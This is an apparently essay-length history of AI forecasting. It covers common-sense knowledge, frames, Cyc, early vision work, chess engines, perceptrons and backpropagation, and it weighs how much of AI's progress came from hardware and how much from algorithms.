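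Minsky and Papert drew part of their case from watching how mathematicians work. Someone finding the volume of an odd shape will try cutting it into familiar shapes, or enclosing it tightly in a familiar one and subtracting the extra volume. These rules of thumb do not appear in the finished proof, but the mathematician might never have found the proof without them. Theorem-proving programs had no easy way to use such rules. Minsky and Papert also doubted that very clever people owe their cleverness mainly to better general methods, and suggested that such people may simply have organised their knowledge better. Yet dozens of researchers, perhaps hundreds, were working on methods of deduction, while the problem of knowledge was "almost universally shunned".

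This was a considerable retreat from the hopes behind the General Problem Solver. In the mid-1970s, Papert and Ira Goldstein, also at MIT, described it as a change of paradigm. They wrote in *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge* that early researchers had hoped to find a few simple and very powerful techniques, but that a decade of experience had shown such techniques to be hopelessly inefficient on complex problems that required a lot of knowledge.

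Goldstein and Papert also argued that hardware was not the fundamental difficulty, although vision and speech would need somewhat more speed and memory. A young child, they said, already has the necessary biological equipment and grows more intelligent by acquiring knowledge. That may well be true of children, and they had a good argument that knowledge was necessary. But the example of children is poor evidence that the computers of the 1970s were adequate, because by Moravec's reckoning a child starts with about a hundred million times the computing power of a PDP-10.

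### The fox, the crow and Janet's ball

The MIT group used stories for small children to find out what kind of knowledge was missing. In one fable, a fox praises the voice of a crow that is holding a piece of meat. The fox asks the crow to sing, and the crow drops the meat. A child who understands the story can say whether the fox really thought the crow had a lovely voice.

Simpler English would not help a program to answer, because the difficulty is in what the story leaves out. Among other things, the program needs to have on file that:

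- speakers have purposes, and may say something for a reason other than its being true;
- praise can be flattery, which makes a vain listener easier to manipulate;
- crows do not sing beautifully;
- foxes in stories are cunning;
- foxes like meat, and this one is not eating it as a favour to the crow.

Minsky and Papert mentioned all of these. They did not mention that the crow is holding the meat in its beak, that it has to open its beak to sing, that unsupported meat falls, or that a fox on the ground can reach what lands there. The trick depends on these facts too. Both men were experts looking for unstated knowledge, but they passed over the physics of the story, presumably because it was too obvious to notice.

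In another story, Janet tells Bill that his ball isn't very good and offers to trade her lollipop for it. Minsky and Papert described four ways a program could handle the remark.

1. Accept it as true. But the ball is perfectly good.
2. Give it a probability of being true. This does nothing to explain why Janet said it.
3. Record that Janet thinks the ball is not very good. They called this a step in the right direction, but "still dead wrong", because Janet wants the ball.
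4. Recognise a bargain. Janet is running the ball down so that Bill will trade it for less.

Even the fourth is not quite enough, because Bill seems to see through her, so the program must also represent what Bill understands about bargaining. To follow two sentences of a children's story, the program needs information about owning and promising, and some way to compare the value of a sweet with that of a toy.

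Minsky and Papert listed more than a dozen such topics and conceded that the catalogue seems endless at first. "But it is not endless. It is only large," they wrote. They expected new concepts to become harder to find after a while, and the theory of each topic to be reasonably compact once somebody had found the right basic elements. They had no finished example to support either expectation. They said that nobody should start compiling the full collection until there were convincing prototypes, and that they were still exploring the problems of building one.

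Eugene Charniak, the graduate student whose work lay behind much of this analysis, worked on mathematical word problems before he turned to stories. In the late 1960s he extended the approach of Bobrow's Student from algebra to calculus, with a program for problems about rates of change. Suppose a 20-foot ladder leans against a house, and its foot is 12 feet from the wall and sliding away at 2 feet a second. How fast is the top coming down? The calculus is easy, and the answer is 1.5 feet a second. But the problem doesn't state that the wall is upright, that the ground is level, or that the ladder stays the same length as it slides. A program that treats "ladder" and "house" only as labels cannot find the right-angled triangle required for the solution. Somebody has to add these facts about ladders, and then other facts for problems about leaking tanks and passing ships.

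Stories were harder, because a story can bring in any subject. Notes of a 1998 lecture by Dreyfus, *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, retell one of Charniak's stories. It is Jack's birthday, and Penny and Janet go to a shop to buy presents. Janet decides on a kite. Penny tells her not to buy it, because Jack has a kite and "will make you take it back". By the usual rules of grammar, "it" should refer to the kite mentioned last, the one Jack already owns, but any four-year-old can tell that it refers to the new one.

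### Frames

Minsky responded by proposing a larger unit of knowledge. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974), he complained that the pieces in most theories were "too minute, local, and unstructured" to explain how well and how fast common sense works. A million separate statements make about 500 billion pairs, any of which might matter. A computer that checked 100,000 pairs a second would need two months to check them all. People understand a sentence in a second or so, which suggests that they have filed related facts together in advance.

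Minsky called such a file a frame. It represents a typical situation, such as a child's birthday party or a certain kind of living room. The upper part of a frame holds what is always true of the situation. The lower part has slots for details, with conditions on what may fill them. Most slots hold a default, a likely value that the program uses until it gets contrary information. A frame also includes information about what usually happens next and what to do if it doesn't.

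Take two sentences that Minsky liked to use: Mary was invited to Jack's party, and she wondered if he would like a kite.

1. The invitation brings up the frame for a child's birthday party, although nobody has mentioned a birthday.
2. The frame has a slot for a present, with the condition that the host should like it.
3. A kite is a toy, and Mary is wondering whether Jack would like one, so the kite fits the slot.
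4. The program concludes that Mary is thinking of giving Jack a kite. If later sentences conflict with this, it looks for a better frame.

The frame makes the inference cheap, since the program never has to consider most of what is on file about kites.

It does not settle the argument between Penny and Janet. For that, a program needs something like the rule that people don't want a second one of something they already have. Dreyfus asked which frame this rule belongs in, since it is not specifically about birthdays or kites. The rule also fails for marbles, cookies and dollar bills, and that exception fails in turn for someone who has too many marbles. One example cannot prove that no set of frames would be good enough, but it shows that frames organise knowledge without reducing the amount that someone has to write. Minsky did not claim that they did, and he apologised in the paper for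 often proposing structures without specifying the processes that would use them.

### Cyc

In 1984 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, began to write the knowledge down. Minsky described his project, Cyc (from "encyclopedia"), as the first large-scale attempt to catalogue common sense. The staff entered facts and rules by hand in a logical language. Lenat hoped that the program would eventually hold enough knowledge to read ordinary texts and add the rest itself.

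Lenat (1987) argued in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* that a program must know a great deal about the world to do a complex task well. When something unexpected happens, it must also fall back on more general knowledge or find an analogy in some remote subject, which a medical program that holds only medical facts cannot do.

Minsky borrowed one of Lenat's examples, the sentence "Fred told the waiter he wanted some chips." A reader infers that Fred wants the chips, not the waiter, and that they are made of potato, not wood. Fred is a customer in a restaurant, a few feet from the waiter, and they share a language. He expects one portion of a few ounces within minutes, and he will start eating soon after it arrives. The scene must take place after 1853, when the potato chip was invented.

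According to Cherniak, Lenat estimated that Cyc would take about 300 programmer-years, spread over a decade, to cover the common-sense knowledge in a one-volume desk encyclopaedia of 30,000 articles. His estimate was a tenth of the labour in Turing's calculation. The actual effort was well over a thousand person-years, and Lenat was still working on Cyc when he died in 2023, almost four decades after he began.

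According to a defence of Cyc on the website Cognitive World, the system contains 15 million rules and assertions. Most are general, such as the rule that whoever owns a thing owns all its parts. Google had 70 billion facts, enough to answer 70 billion questions. Because Cyc can reason a few steps from what it has, its defenders claim that it can answer "trillions of trillions of trillions" of queries. They say it can look up a date of birth when it needs one.

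The number of questions Cyc can answer is a poor measure of its common sense, though this defence is right that a count of entries understates what Cyc can do. A pocket calculator that multiplies eight-digit numbers can answer several quadrillion multiplication questions. A better measure is how often a program has the knowledge it needs in an ordinary situation. Companies and government agencies found specialised uses for Cyc, but it never became the general reader of texts that Lenat had hoped for. Three decades after Lenat started, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus still described the field's progress on ordinary common sense as extremely slow in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

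Cyc held about fifteen times as many entries as Minsky and Papert had asked for. Their number was not necessarily too low, because Cyc's assertions may be smaller than their statements, and Minsky had always required that the knowledge be well organised. If it was high enough, nearly all of the difficulty lies in organising the knowledge. In 2000 Minsky blamed the limits of existing machines on the search for one best way to represent knowledge, when people seem to use several at once. By 2005 a team had shown that people could type in millions of facts, but nobody had shown how to organise them so that a machine could use them as a child does.

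Minsky saw no easy way to avoid typing in common-sense knowledge. He argued that a program could not collect it from the Web because people find most of it too obvious to write down. In the 2005 draft he added that he expected very large neural networks never to become very clever. Neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text have since learned a great deal of common sense, so people's writing must reveal more of it than he thought.

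### A summer for vision

The founders also underestimated perception. In July 1966 Papert wrote a short memo, *The Summer Vision Project*, proposing that the MIT laboratory's summer workers build a large part of a visual system that summer. He divided the task so that each worker could take a separate piece. The program was to take a picture from an electronic camera and divide it into likely objects, likely background and chaos. It would then describe the regions and finally name the objects by matching them with a list of known ones.

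Papert's memo set out a summer project on vision for a group. In July the group would work on balls, cylinders and bricks against a plain background. In August it would go on to objects with more complicated surfaces, such as a cigarette packet with writing on it, and then to tools and cups. These aims were more limited than in the popular version of the story, in which Minsky gave the whole problem of vision to a single undergraduate as a summer job, but they were still much too ambitious. The summer ended without a program that could achieve them.

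The December 1970 proposal indicates how far the laboratory had got four years later. A typical program measured the light at each point, sharpened the contrasts, picked out edges, grouped them into objects and then identified the objects. Each stage made mistakes that the next had to work with. Minsky and Papert wrote that the results "have never been satisfactory under real-world conditions".

The summer workers would have needed to find edges before they could do much else, and finding edges had become a subject for several dissertations. A real edge may fade out, and a highlight or a crack may look like one. Arnold Griffith's program therefore began with a cautious stage that often missed real lines but seldom reported false ones. A later stage checked whether the lines made sensible shapes, and had the program re-examine the image more closely wherever one seemed to be missing. Adolfo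 Guzman's program could sort the lines of a complicated drawing into separate solid objects, but it often failed on a wall of identical blocks. Minsky and Papert said that they "still scarcely understand" texture, and programs were far from being able to pick out a cup on a patterned tablecloth.

Papert's schedule for July 1966 called for more or less the ability to group the features of a scene correctly into parts and wholes. In his 1974 paper on frames, Minsky wrote that researchers had only recently seen the first signs of an adequate ability to do this.

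By 1982 Minsky had an explanation for why a program could do college calculus in 1961, while robots could not see and stack a child's blocks until around 1970. He argued that much expert thinking is simpler than the thinking in a child's play. The rules of calculus were very hard to discover, but there are few of them. A child who builds a toy house has to combine knowledge of shape, balance, space and time, and keep track of what goes where. Researchers had judged difficulty by how hard people find a task, and people find seeing easy because they cannot observe the work it takes.

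### Too large to check

Even a team that had written down all the knowledge and organised it well would still have had to find the mistakes. None of the early estimates allowed for that, apart from Turing's remark about the wastepaper basket. Cherniak pointed out that testing accounts for most of the cost of a software project, and that about one error per hundred statements remains even after proper testing. He imagined a mind's program of ten million elements, each a hundred statements long. At that rate, its billion statements would contain ten million errors.

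Cherniak estimated that the program for a mind would be more than a hundred times the size of the software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan of the 1980s for a shield against nuclear missiles. Estimates for the missile shield software ran to about ten million lines. David Parnas, a computer scientist, had resigned from an advisory panel in 1985 because he believed that nobody could make such software trustworthy.

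Besides size, he worried that an error in one place would spread, because beliefs depend on one another. A mind also has to use quick methods that are sometimes wrong, because reliable ones take too long. A computer that checked one line of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton could not test 138 independent beliefs for consistency in the whole history of the universe. Engineers can therefore ask only whether a mind's program is right often enough in the cases that matter, not whether it is correct. To identify those cases, they would need to describe the full variety of human purposes, which is much of what the program was supposed to contain.

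Cherniak concluded that people might build a complete program for the human mind, or receive one from Martians, and be unable to establish that it was the right one. He allowed that some simpler program, unlike a human mind, might produce the full range of intelligent behaviour. His argument is therefore a bigger problem for psychologists, who want to know whether a program matches the mind, than for engineers, who can use a machine they don't fully understand. Turing had foreseen this as well, and wanted to allow for machines that worked even though their builders could not satisfactorily describe how.

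One of Cherniak's comparisons supports Turing's idea of a child machine, by suggesting that the instructions for building something that learns may be much shorter than a list of everything it will learn. Cherniak estimated that the part of human DNA that describes the brain would fill 10,000 to 30,000 typed pages. At his rate of 60 pages to a million bits, that is about 170 million to 500 million bits, which is less than Turing's figure of a billion and far less than a complete program for an adult mind.

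Minsky had changed his mind about the difficulty of AI some years before Cherniak wrote. In 1982, fifteen years after he predicted that a generation would be enough, he told a reporter that "the AI problem is one of the hardest science has ever undertaken", which Dreyfus quoted. In his essay of the same year, Minsky still maintained that nobody could point to a basic difference between human minds and possible machines. But he expected it to be a long time before anyone knew enough about common sense to make a machine as smart as a person. He was content to leave the choice of whether to build machines better than ourselves "to future generations".

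## Was hardware or software the larger shortfall?

Minsky and McCarthy blamed AI's delay on a lack of ideas, while Moravec blamed slow computers. In most of the field nobody can test one explanation against the other, because programs and computers improved together. Chess is an exception because players have ratings, old programs survive, and anyone can run a new program on an old or slowed-down machine. The results suggest that in 1967, the year of Simon's deadline, no computer was fast enough for a champion-level program and nobody could have written one. By about 1980 the fastest computers were probably fast enough, and the remaining shortfall was in software.

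### A few good moves or all of them

Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted their 1958 chess program to choose moves roughly as people do, by looking at a few and understanding them. It worked from goals such as keeping material level, controlling the centre and bringing out the pieces. Each goal had one routine that proposed moves and another that judged where they led. The program followed a line of play until the position was quiet, then chose the first move that seemed good enough. The team expected the JOHNNIAC computer to take an hour or more per move, and the program played poorly.

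Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT, did better with the same general approach. His program, Mac Hack, used about fifty rules of thumb to rank the moves in a position. It then examined at most 15 moves at each of the first two plies, nine at each of the next two and seven at the fifth. In 1967 it became the first program to compete in tournaments against people, and it played about as well as an average club player.

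A chess program that discards moves without examining them may discard the best one. If its rules keep the best move 95% of the time, the chance that they keep it throughout a 40-move game is only 13% (0.95^40), and a single oversight can lose the game. A program that examines every legal move can't make this mistake within the depth it reaches. An early sign of the difference came in 1966–67, when a program that McCarthy's group had brought from MIT to Stanford played a four-game match by telegraph against one from a Moscow physics institute. The American program was selective, while the Soviet one examined every move. The Soviet program won 3–1, and both its wins came in the games where it looked five plies ahead instead of three.

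David Slate and Larry Atkin, at Northwestern University, started with a selective program too. They abandoned it in 1973, and their next program searched every move. By 1976 they had reached version 4.5, which ran on a Control Data supercomputer and usually looked about six plies ahead. At a California tournament that July, Chess 4.5 won all five of its games in a section for average tournament players. In February 1977 it won the Minnesota Open, where several of its opponents were just below master level.

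IBM's Deep Blue took the same method much further. Feng-hsiung Hsu, Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane built it around 480 chips made only for chess. In May 1997 it beat Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½. It searched every move to about 12 plies and followed forcing lines much deeper. Its evaluation of a position drew on some 8,000 features, and grandmasters had prepared its openings, so it was not pure brute force. But it still searched far more than the handful of well-chosen lines that Simon had expected.

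The table gives strength as an Elo rating, the usual measure in chess. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about three points out of every four.

| Program | Moves examined | Usual depth | Positions per second | Approximate strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958 | a few, proposed by goals | varied | very few | beginner |
| Mac Hack, 1967 | up to 15 | 5 plies | ten or so | 1,400–1,500 |
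| Chess 4.5, 1976–77 | all | 6 plies | a few thousand | 2,000 |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | all | 12 plies | up to 200 million | about 2,800 |

If Chess 4.5 examined 3,000 positions a second, Deep Blue was about 67,000 times faster. With alpha-beta pruning at its best, each extra ply multiplies the number of positions to examine by about six, so a machine that much faster should search about six plies deeper (log 67,000 / log 6 = 6.2). Deep Blue did, so speed explains nearly all of its extra depth.

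Deep Blue beat Kasparov in one short match, but as AI Impacts points out, that did not prove it was the stronger player overall. On the Swedish rating list for chess programs, a machine first passed the highest human rating, Kasparov's 2,851, in 2006, when Rybka reached 2,902. Programs improved steadily up to that point, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump between 1984 and 2018 worth more than ten years of ordinary progress.

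### Modern programs on old machines

Rybka earned its rating on an ordinary computer, so by 2006 programmers needed far less hardware than Deep Blue had. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, tried to find out how much less. He cut the computation that Stockfish, a leading free chess program, could use per move to match older machines. At full strength, Stockfish 8 was rated about 3,400. On the equivalent of a good 1997 home computer, it still reached about 3,000, according to his follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. It fell to Kasparov's level on the equivalent of a 100 MHz Intel 486, a chip sold in 1994. Hippke concluded that chess hardware had been ready about ten years before the programs.

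The experiment was a little generous to the old machines because Hippke gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which he admitted was almost unheard of on a 486. One player recalled in the TalkChess thread *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz* that such computers had four to eight megabytes. Extra memory helps a chess program only modestly, so the shortage probably moves the date by a year or so. The same thread includes an estimated rating of 2,900 to 2,950 for a later Stockfish on a 75 MHz Pentium.

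The reverse experiment runs an old program on a modern computer. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Rebel 6, a strong program of the mid-1990s, played 1,000 games against Stockfish overnight and lost every one. This shows that chess programs did not improve only because computers did. It doesn't measure the gap in strength between the two programs, because a rating can't be calculated for a player who never scores.

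A champion-level program could probably have run well before 1994 on a more expensive machine. A 100 MHz 486 carries out at most 100 million instructions a second. The Cray-1, a supercomputer first delivered in 1976, could start 80 million a second and had up to eight megabytes of memory. It also worked in 64-bit words, which suit a program like Stockfish that stores the board as one bit per square. Someone who knew everything Stockfish's programmers know might therefore have written a program that beat the world champion around 1980, some 17 years before Deep Blue. That date could easily be wrong by several years, because instructions on different machines do different amounts of work.

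Even with later chess software, the computers of the time were too slow to meet Simon's date. The fastest computer of 1967, the Control Data 6600, was between a thirtieth and a tenth as fast as the 486. Tests of Houdini 3, a program from 2012, suggest how much a slower computer weakens play. Halving the number of positions it could examine lowered its rating by 79 points when it started from four million per move, and by 280 points when it started from 8,000. At those rates, a program that plays like Kasparov on a 486 would have a rating of between 2,000 and 2,350 on the 6600, far better than Mac Hack but hundreds of points short of a champion. On an IBM 704, it would examine perhaps 150 positions per move and play like a beginner, if it fitted in memory at all.

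Software's contribution is also hard to separate from hardware's. Stockfish's programmers accept a change only after volunteers' computers have played thousands of test games with it, which nobody could have afforded in 1980. Many of the changes may also help little on a slow machine. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered prizes of up to $10,000 for experiments on this, because he wanted to know how easy it is to improve software when the hardware stays the same.

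### What *Perceptrons* proved

The methods behind today's language models descend from work that Minsky and Papert dismissed. In their December 1970 proposal, they called the perceptron research of the 1960s a "serious deflection". The perceptron was a simple neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in the late 1950s. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. When the perceptron gets a training example wrong, the training procedure shifts the weights slightly towards the right answer. If some set of weights classifies every training example correctly, the procedure will find one.

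Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) dealt with tasks that a perceptron cannot do, whatever its weights and threshold. The smallest example is answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on.

1. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the answer must be no, so *t* is at least 0.
2. With only the first input on, the answer must be yes, so *a* is greater than *t*.
3. With only the second on, *b* must be greater than *t* for the same reason.
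4. With both on, the total is *a* + *b*, which is more than 2*t* and so more than *t*. The perceptron answers yes when it should answer no.

Rosenblatt's machines were slightly more complex. They had a layer of fixed detectors between the image and the weights, and each detector took input from some of the image's points. Minsky and Papert proved that extra detectors don't solve the problem if each covers only a small part of the image. To tell whether the number of black points is odd, a machine needs at least one detector that takes input from every point. To tell whether a figure is all in one piece, it needs some detectors whose number of inputs grows without limit as the image grows, so for a large image the detectors would do most of the computation.

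None of this applies to a network with another layer of adjustable units. In the two-input problem, one unit can respond when at least one input is on and another when both are. The output unit subtracts the second from the first, which always gives the right answer. Minsky and Papert knew that more layers could compute more. Their doubts about how well such networks would learn rested on "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", not on a theorem, and they called for research to confirm or reject that judgment.

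Many readers missed the distinction. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter from a university course, says that the theorems were correct, but that people's interpretation of them led researchers to nearly abandon neural networks for more than a decade. Papert later partly conceded this in *One AI or Many?*, which compares neural networks to Snow White, who was still alive when he and Minsky brought back a pig's heart as proof of her death.

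Minsky conceded much less. In a filmed interview, he complained of a "false rumor" that researchers had escaped the limits he had found, and said that the problem remained for networks with many layers but no loops. He had a point about learning. A network with enough units in a second layer can tell an odd number of dots from an even one, but the usual training methods often fail to find the right weights when there are many inputs. He was wrong if he meant that the 1969 proofs covered deeper networks. The odd-even problem also mattered very little in practice, because people wanted networks to recognise handwriting and speech.

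### A training method, then data and speed

In 1969, researchers had no way to train a deeper network. The training data show what the output unit should have produced, but not what the units in the middle should have. Friedberg's self-programming machine had failed because of this same credit-assignment problem. Backpropagation solves it by using units that respond smoothly instead of switching abruptly at a threshold, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the error. It then uses the chain rule of calculus to calculate the size of that change for every weight, working backwards from the output. Paul Werbos proposed the method for networks in 1974, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986.

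The calculus was centuries old, so lack of computing power doesn't explain the wait for the idea. It wouldn't have prevented a modest success either. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network to read handwritten digits from American envelopes, and it misread about 5% of new digits. The network had 64,660 connections and went through 7,291 training images 23 times. At roughly six operations per connection per image, training took about 65 billion operations. An IBM 704 could have done that in two months if every operation were a floating-point addition, or in nearly four if half were multiplications.

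A machine from 1955 could therefore have learned to read handwritten digits if anyone had known how to train it and had prepared the images. Minsky thought a 704 might one day read handwriting faster than a person, but this network would have been slower, taking more than ten seconds per digit.

Larger tasks needed far more computation and data. AlexNet, the network that convinced most researchers of the method's power, learned in 2012 to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Its training took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would have kept an IBM 704 busy for more than a million years. It also needed 1.2 million labelled photographs, which its builders could get only because people had put photographs on the web.

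New ideas continued to help after that. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) mentions two cases. The programmer Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's network using methods from 2022 and cut its errors by 60%. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet with 44 times less training computation.

### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, sided with Moravec in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers, he wrote, had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first and satisfied them, but progress levelled off, and others overtook them by using search or learning on a much larger scale. His examples were chess, Go,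 speech recognition and computer vision.

Minsky and McCarthy could reject the conclusion without disputing the history. McCarthy had called chess the fruit fly of AI, a simple case that should reveal general principles. After Deep Blue's win, he complained that researchers had behaved like geneticists who bred fruit flies to race instead of learning from them.

Later chess programs offer evidence for both answers. In 2018 DeepMind reported that AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish while examining about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. It used a neural network to pick out promising moves, which is close to what Simon had wanted in 1958. AlphaZero learned to pick them by playing itself, not from hand-written rules, and DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors to generate the games. Human-like selection eventually won, but learning it took an enormous amount of computation.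 Hippke also notes that neural-network programs lose more strength than older ones when they run on slow machines.

Sutton thought the ideas that last are the ones that keep improving as computers get faster. His lesson is sometimes taken to mean that ideas don't matter, but search and learning are themselves ideas, and backpropagation is a particularly good one.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) estimates that computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement in results in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. It also finds that steady gains required exponential growth in computing power. The upper figures probably overstate hardware's contribution, because programs and computers improved over the same years and a statistical comparison can easily attribute gains from one to the other.

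### Measuring progress in language models

Researchers can test this more directly with language models, because they know roughly how much computation went into training many of them. They define algorithmic progress as improvement in methods that achieves the same performance with less computation. If last year's methods needed 10²⁵ operations to reach some score and this year's need a fifth of that, progress was fivefold.

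*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated the rate of algorithmic progress from models released between 2012 and 2023 at nearly threefold a year, or 22,000-fold over the whole period. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) compared models even when they had never taken the same test. They gave each model one number for capability and each test one for difficulty. They assumed that a model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability, and chose the numbers that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They estimated algorithmic progress at about sixfold a year.

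Other methods give very different answers. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) considers only how little computation later developers needed to match a level already reached. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of methods and public training text from 2019 to 2025. Better text cut the computation required by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs and training settings cut it by a factor of 3.7, for a combined factor of 44 over six years.

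| Source | What it compares | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models at a fixed amount of computation, 2019–2025 | about 1.9× |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Training computation for a given accuracy in predicting text, 2012–2023 | about 3× |
| Ho and colleagues | Training computation for a given capability across many tests | about 6× |
| MIRI | Training computation to match an existing model, 2023–2025 | 16–60× |

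Whether algorithms or computation contributed more depends on which of these figures one accepts. The computation used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 44% of the combined growth if they improved threefold a year, and 56% if they improved sixfold.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Even some of the Claude models that were the best available when released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He is better placed to know than outsiders, who have to guess how much computation was used. But he also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

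Some recent progress is hard to attribute to either hardware or software. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the errors OpenAI's models make in predicting text have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The cause can't be determined from the error rate alone, and this measure also omits whatever a model learns after pretraining. According to Radar Digital's (2026) account of Kaplan's figures, three successive Claude models were almost equally good at predicting text, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The later gains came from reinforcement learning, which is a software method but also requires a lot of computation.

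### Improvements that work only at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the improvements behind the 22,000-fold gain. They removed improvements from a small network one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but a network with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the older design they compared it with. Even with generous allowances for improvements they hadn't tested, the total gain stayed under a hundredfold.

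Most of the rest seems to come from one change that matters more as models grow. Before 2017 the leading language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. The Transformer, which replaced them, lets each token draw directly on all the tokens before it. A Transformer needed about eight times less computation than an LSTM to reach a low standard of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to an amount of computation typical of 2023 and got a factor of 352. Researchers also learned to better balance a model's size with the amount of text it reads, which added a factor of 3.7 at that scale. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the gain that Gundlach's team could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

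The factor of 352 is uncertain, because the largest network in these experiments had 29 million connection strengths and notable models of 2023 had thousands of times as many. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also supports the general pattern. It examines well-known improvements case by case and finds that the most valuable ones tend to depend on large amounts of computation.

If the pattern is right, there is no single answer to whether hardware or software contributed more. A laboratory might move from LSTMs to Transformers and also raise its computing budget from a very small one to the 2023 level. If it changes the design first, the new design cuts the computing needed eightfold, and we would attribute the remaining improvement to the larger budget. If it changes the design last, the cut is 352-fold, even though the final model is the same.

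The effect can make progress appear where there is none. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same kind of Transformer every year, using more computation each time. Its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the problem but thinks it barely affects companies' own figures, since they probably compare models only a few months apart, too short a time for budgets to grow much.

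Gains can also be counted twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) describes a company that uses its chips at 60% of their capacity, buys more, and drops to 40% because the larger system is harder to coordinate. If its engineers get back to 60%, they have made a real 1.5-fold improvement, but anyone who counts it as algorithmic progress and also counts all the new chips has counted it twice. The same post breaks down the fall in the cost of matching GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, from about $43,000 to $73 in seven years. A plausible split is sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from fitting the program to the chips and eightfold from better training text. On those figures, better text contributed the most, which fits the knowledge theory that Minsky and Papert favoured in 1970, although they expected people to write the knowledge down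 specifically for machines to use.

Patel and Han also doubt that efficiency is the right measure of a good idea. They think recent work on model design was valuable mainly because it made very large training runs possible, by stopping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. The objection applies with more force to the 1960s. An efficiency ratio compares two methods that can both do the job, and the General Problem Solver could not have learned English from a library on any computer, so its efficiency at that task cannot be compared with a language model's.

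Finding better methods also takes computing power, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of progress depends on researchers' labour to the power 0.55 and on computing power for experiments to the power 0.45. The exponents are a guess, but if they are right, doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, and doubling both labour and computing power doubles it.

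*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much computation researchers used to develop 36 improvements found in two recent language models. Half of the improvements could each have been developed with no more computation than was used to train GPT-2, so developing a good idea can take fairly little computation by modern standards. But training GPT-2 took around 10²¹ operations, about a hundred million times as many as an IBM 704 could carry out in thirty years. Researchers in the 1960s could have invented backpropagation with pencil and paper and tested it on handwritten digits, but they had no way to find out what it would do when trained on a library's worth of text.

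## What did critics say at the time, and what followed?

The first objection reached the journal only a month or two after Simon's banquet talk was printed. In *On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, Bellman (1958) sarcastically advised anyone who wanted to be honoured as a prophet in his own time to follow the "Principle of Optimism" and never make negative predictions. Richard Bellman worked at RAND, as Newell had, and the extract in Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* begins with his list of the four ten-year forecasts. He seems to have been complaining about incentives. Someone who promises a chess champion within ten years gets attention at once and can still say that it is coming if it is late, while someone who says that it will never come risks being embarrassed by a single good program.

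This helps to explain why optimistic forecasts are so common, but it can't show that any particular one is wrong. It was also only half true, because although the best-known sceptic of the 1960s was embarrassed in exactly this way, people have been quoting Simon's missed dates against him for more than sixty years.

Mortimer Taube, a librarian and a pioneer of information retrieval, attacked the field in his 1961 book *Computers and Common Sense*. One of his arguments relied on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any consistent set of mechanical proof rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a true statement about whole numbers that the rules can't prove. According to the argument, a mathematician can see that the statement is true, and so can do something that no machine can.

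The argument is weak. The mathematician can see that the statement is true only if he knows that the rules are consistent, and nobody could know that about rules complicated enough to describe a mind. The theorem also applies only to machines that never make mistakes. A machine that guesses and is sometimes wrong is in the same position as a person. Turing had made much the same reply in 1950, when he pointed out that nobody had proved that people are free of such limits. In any case, a machine that could not prove Gödel's statement could still play chess or translate Russian.

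### How long, and with what kind of machine?

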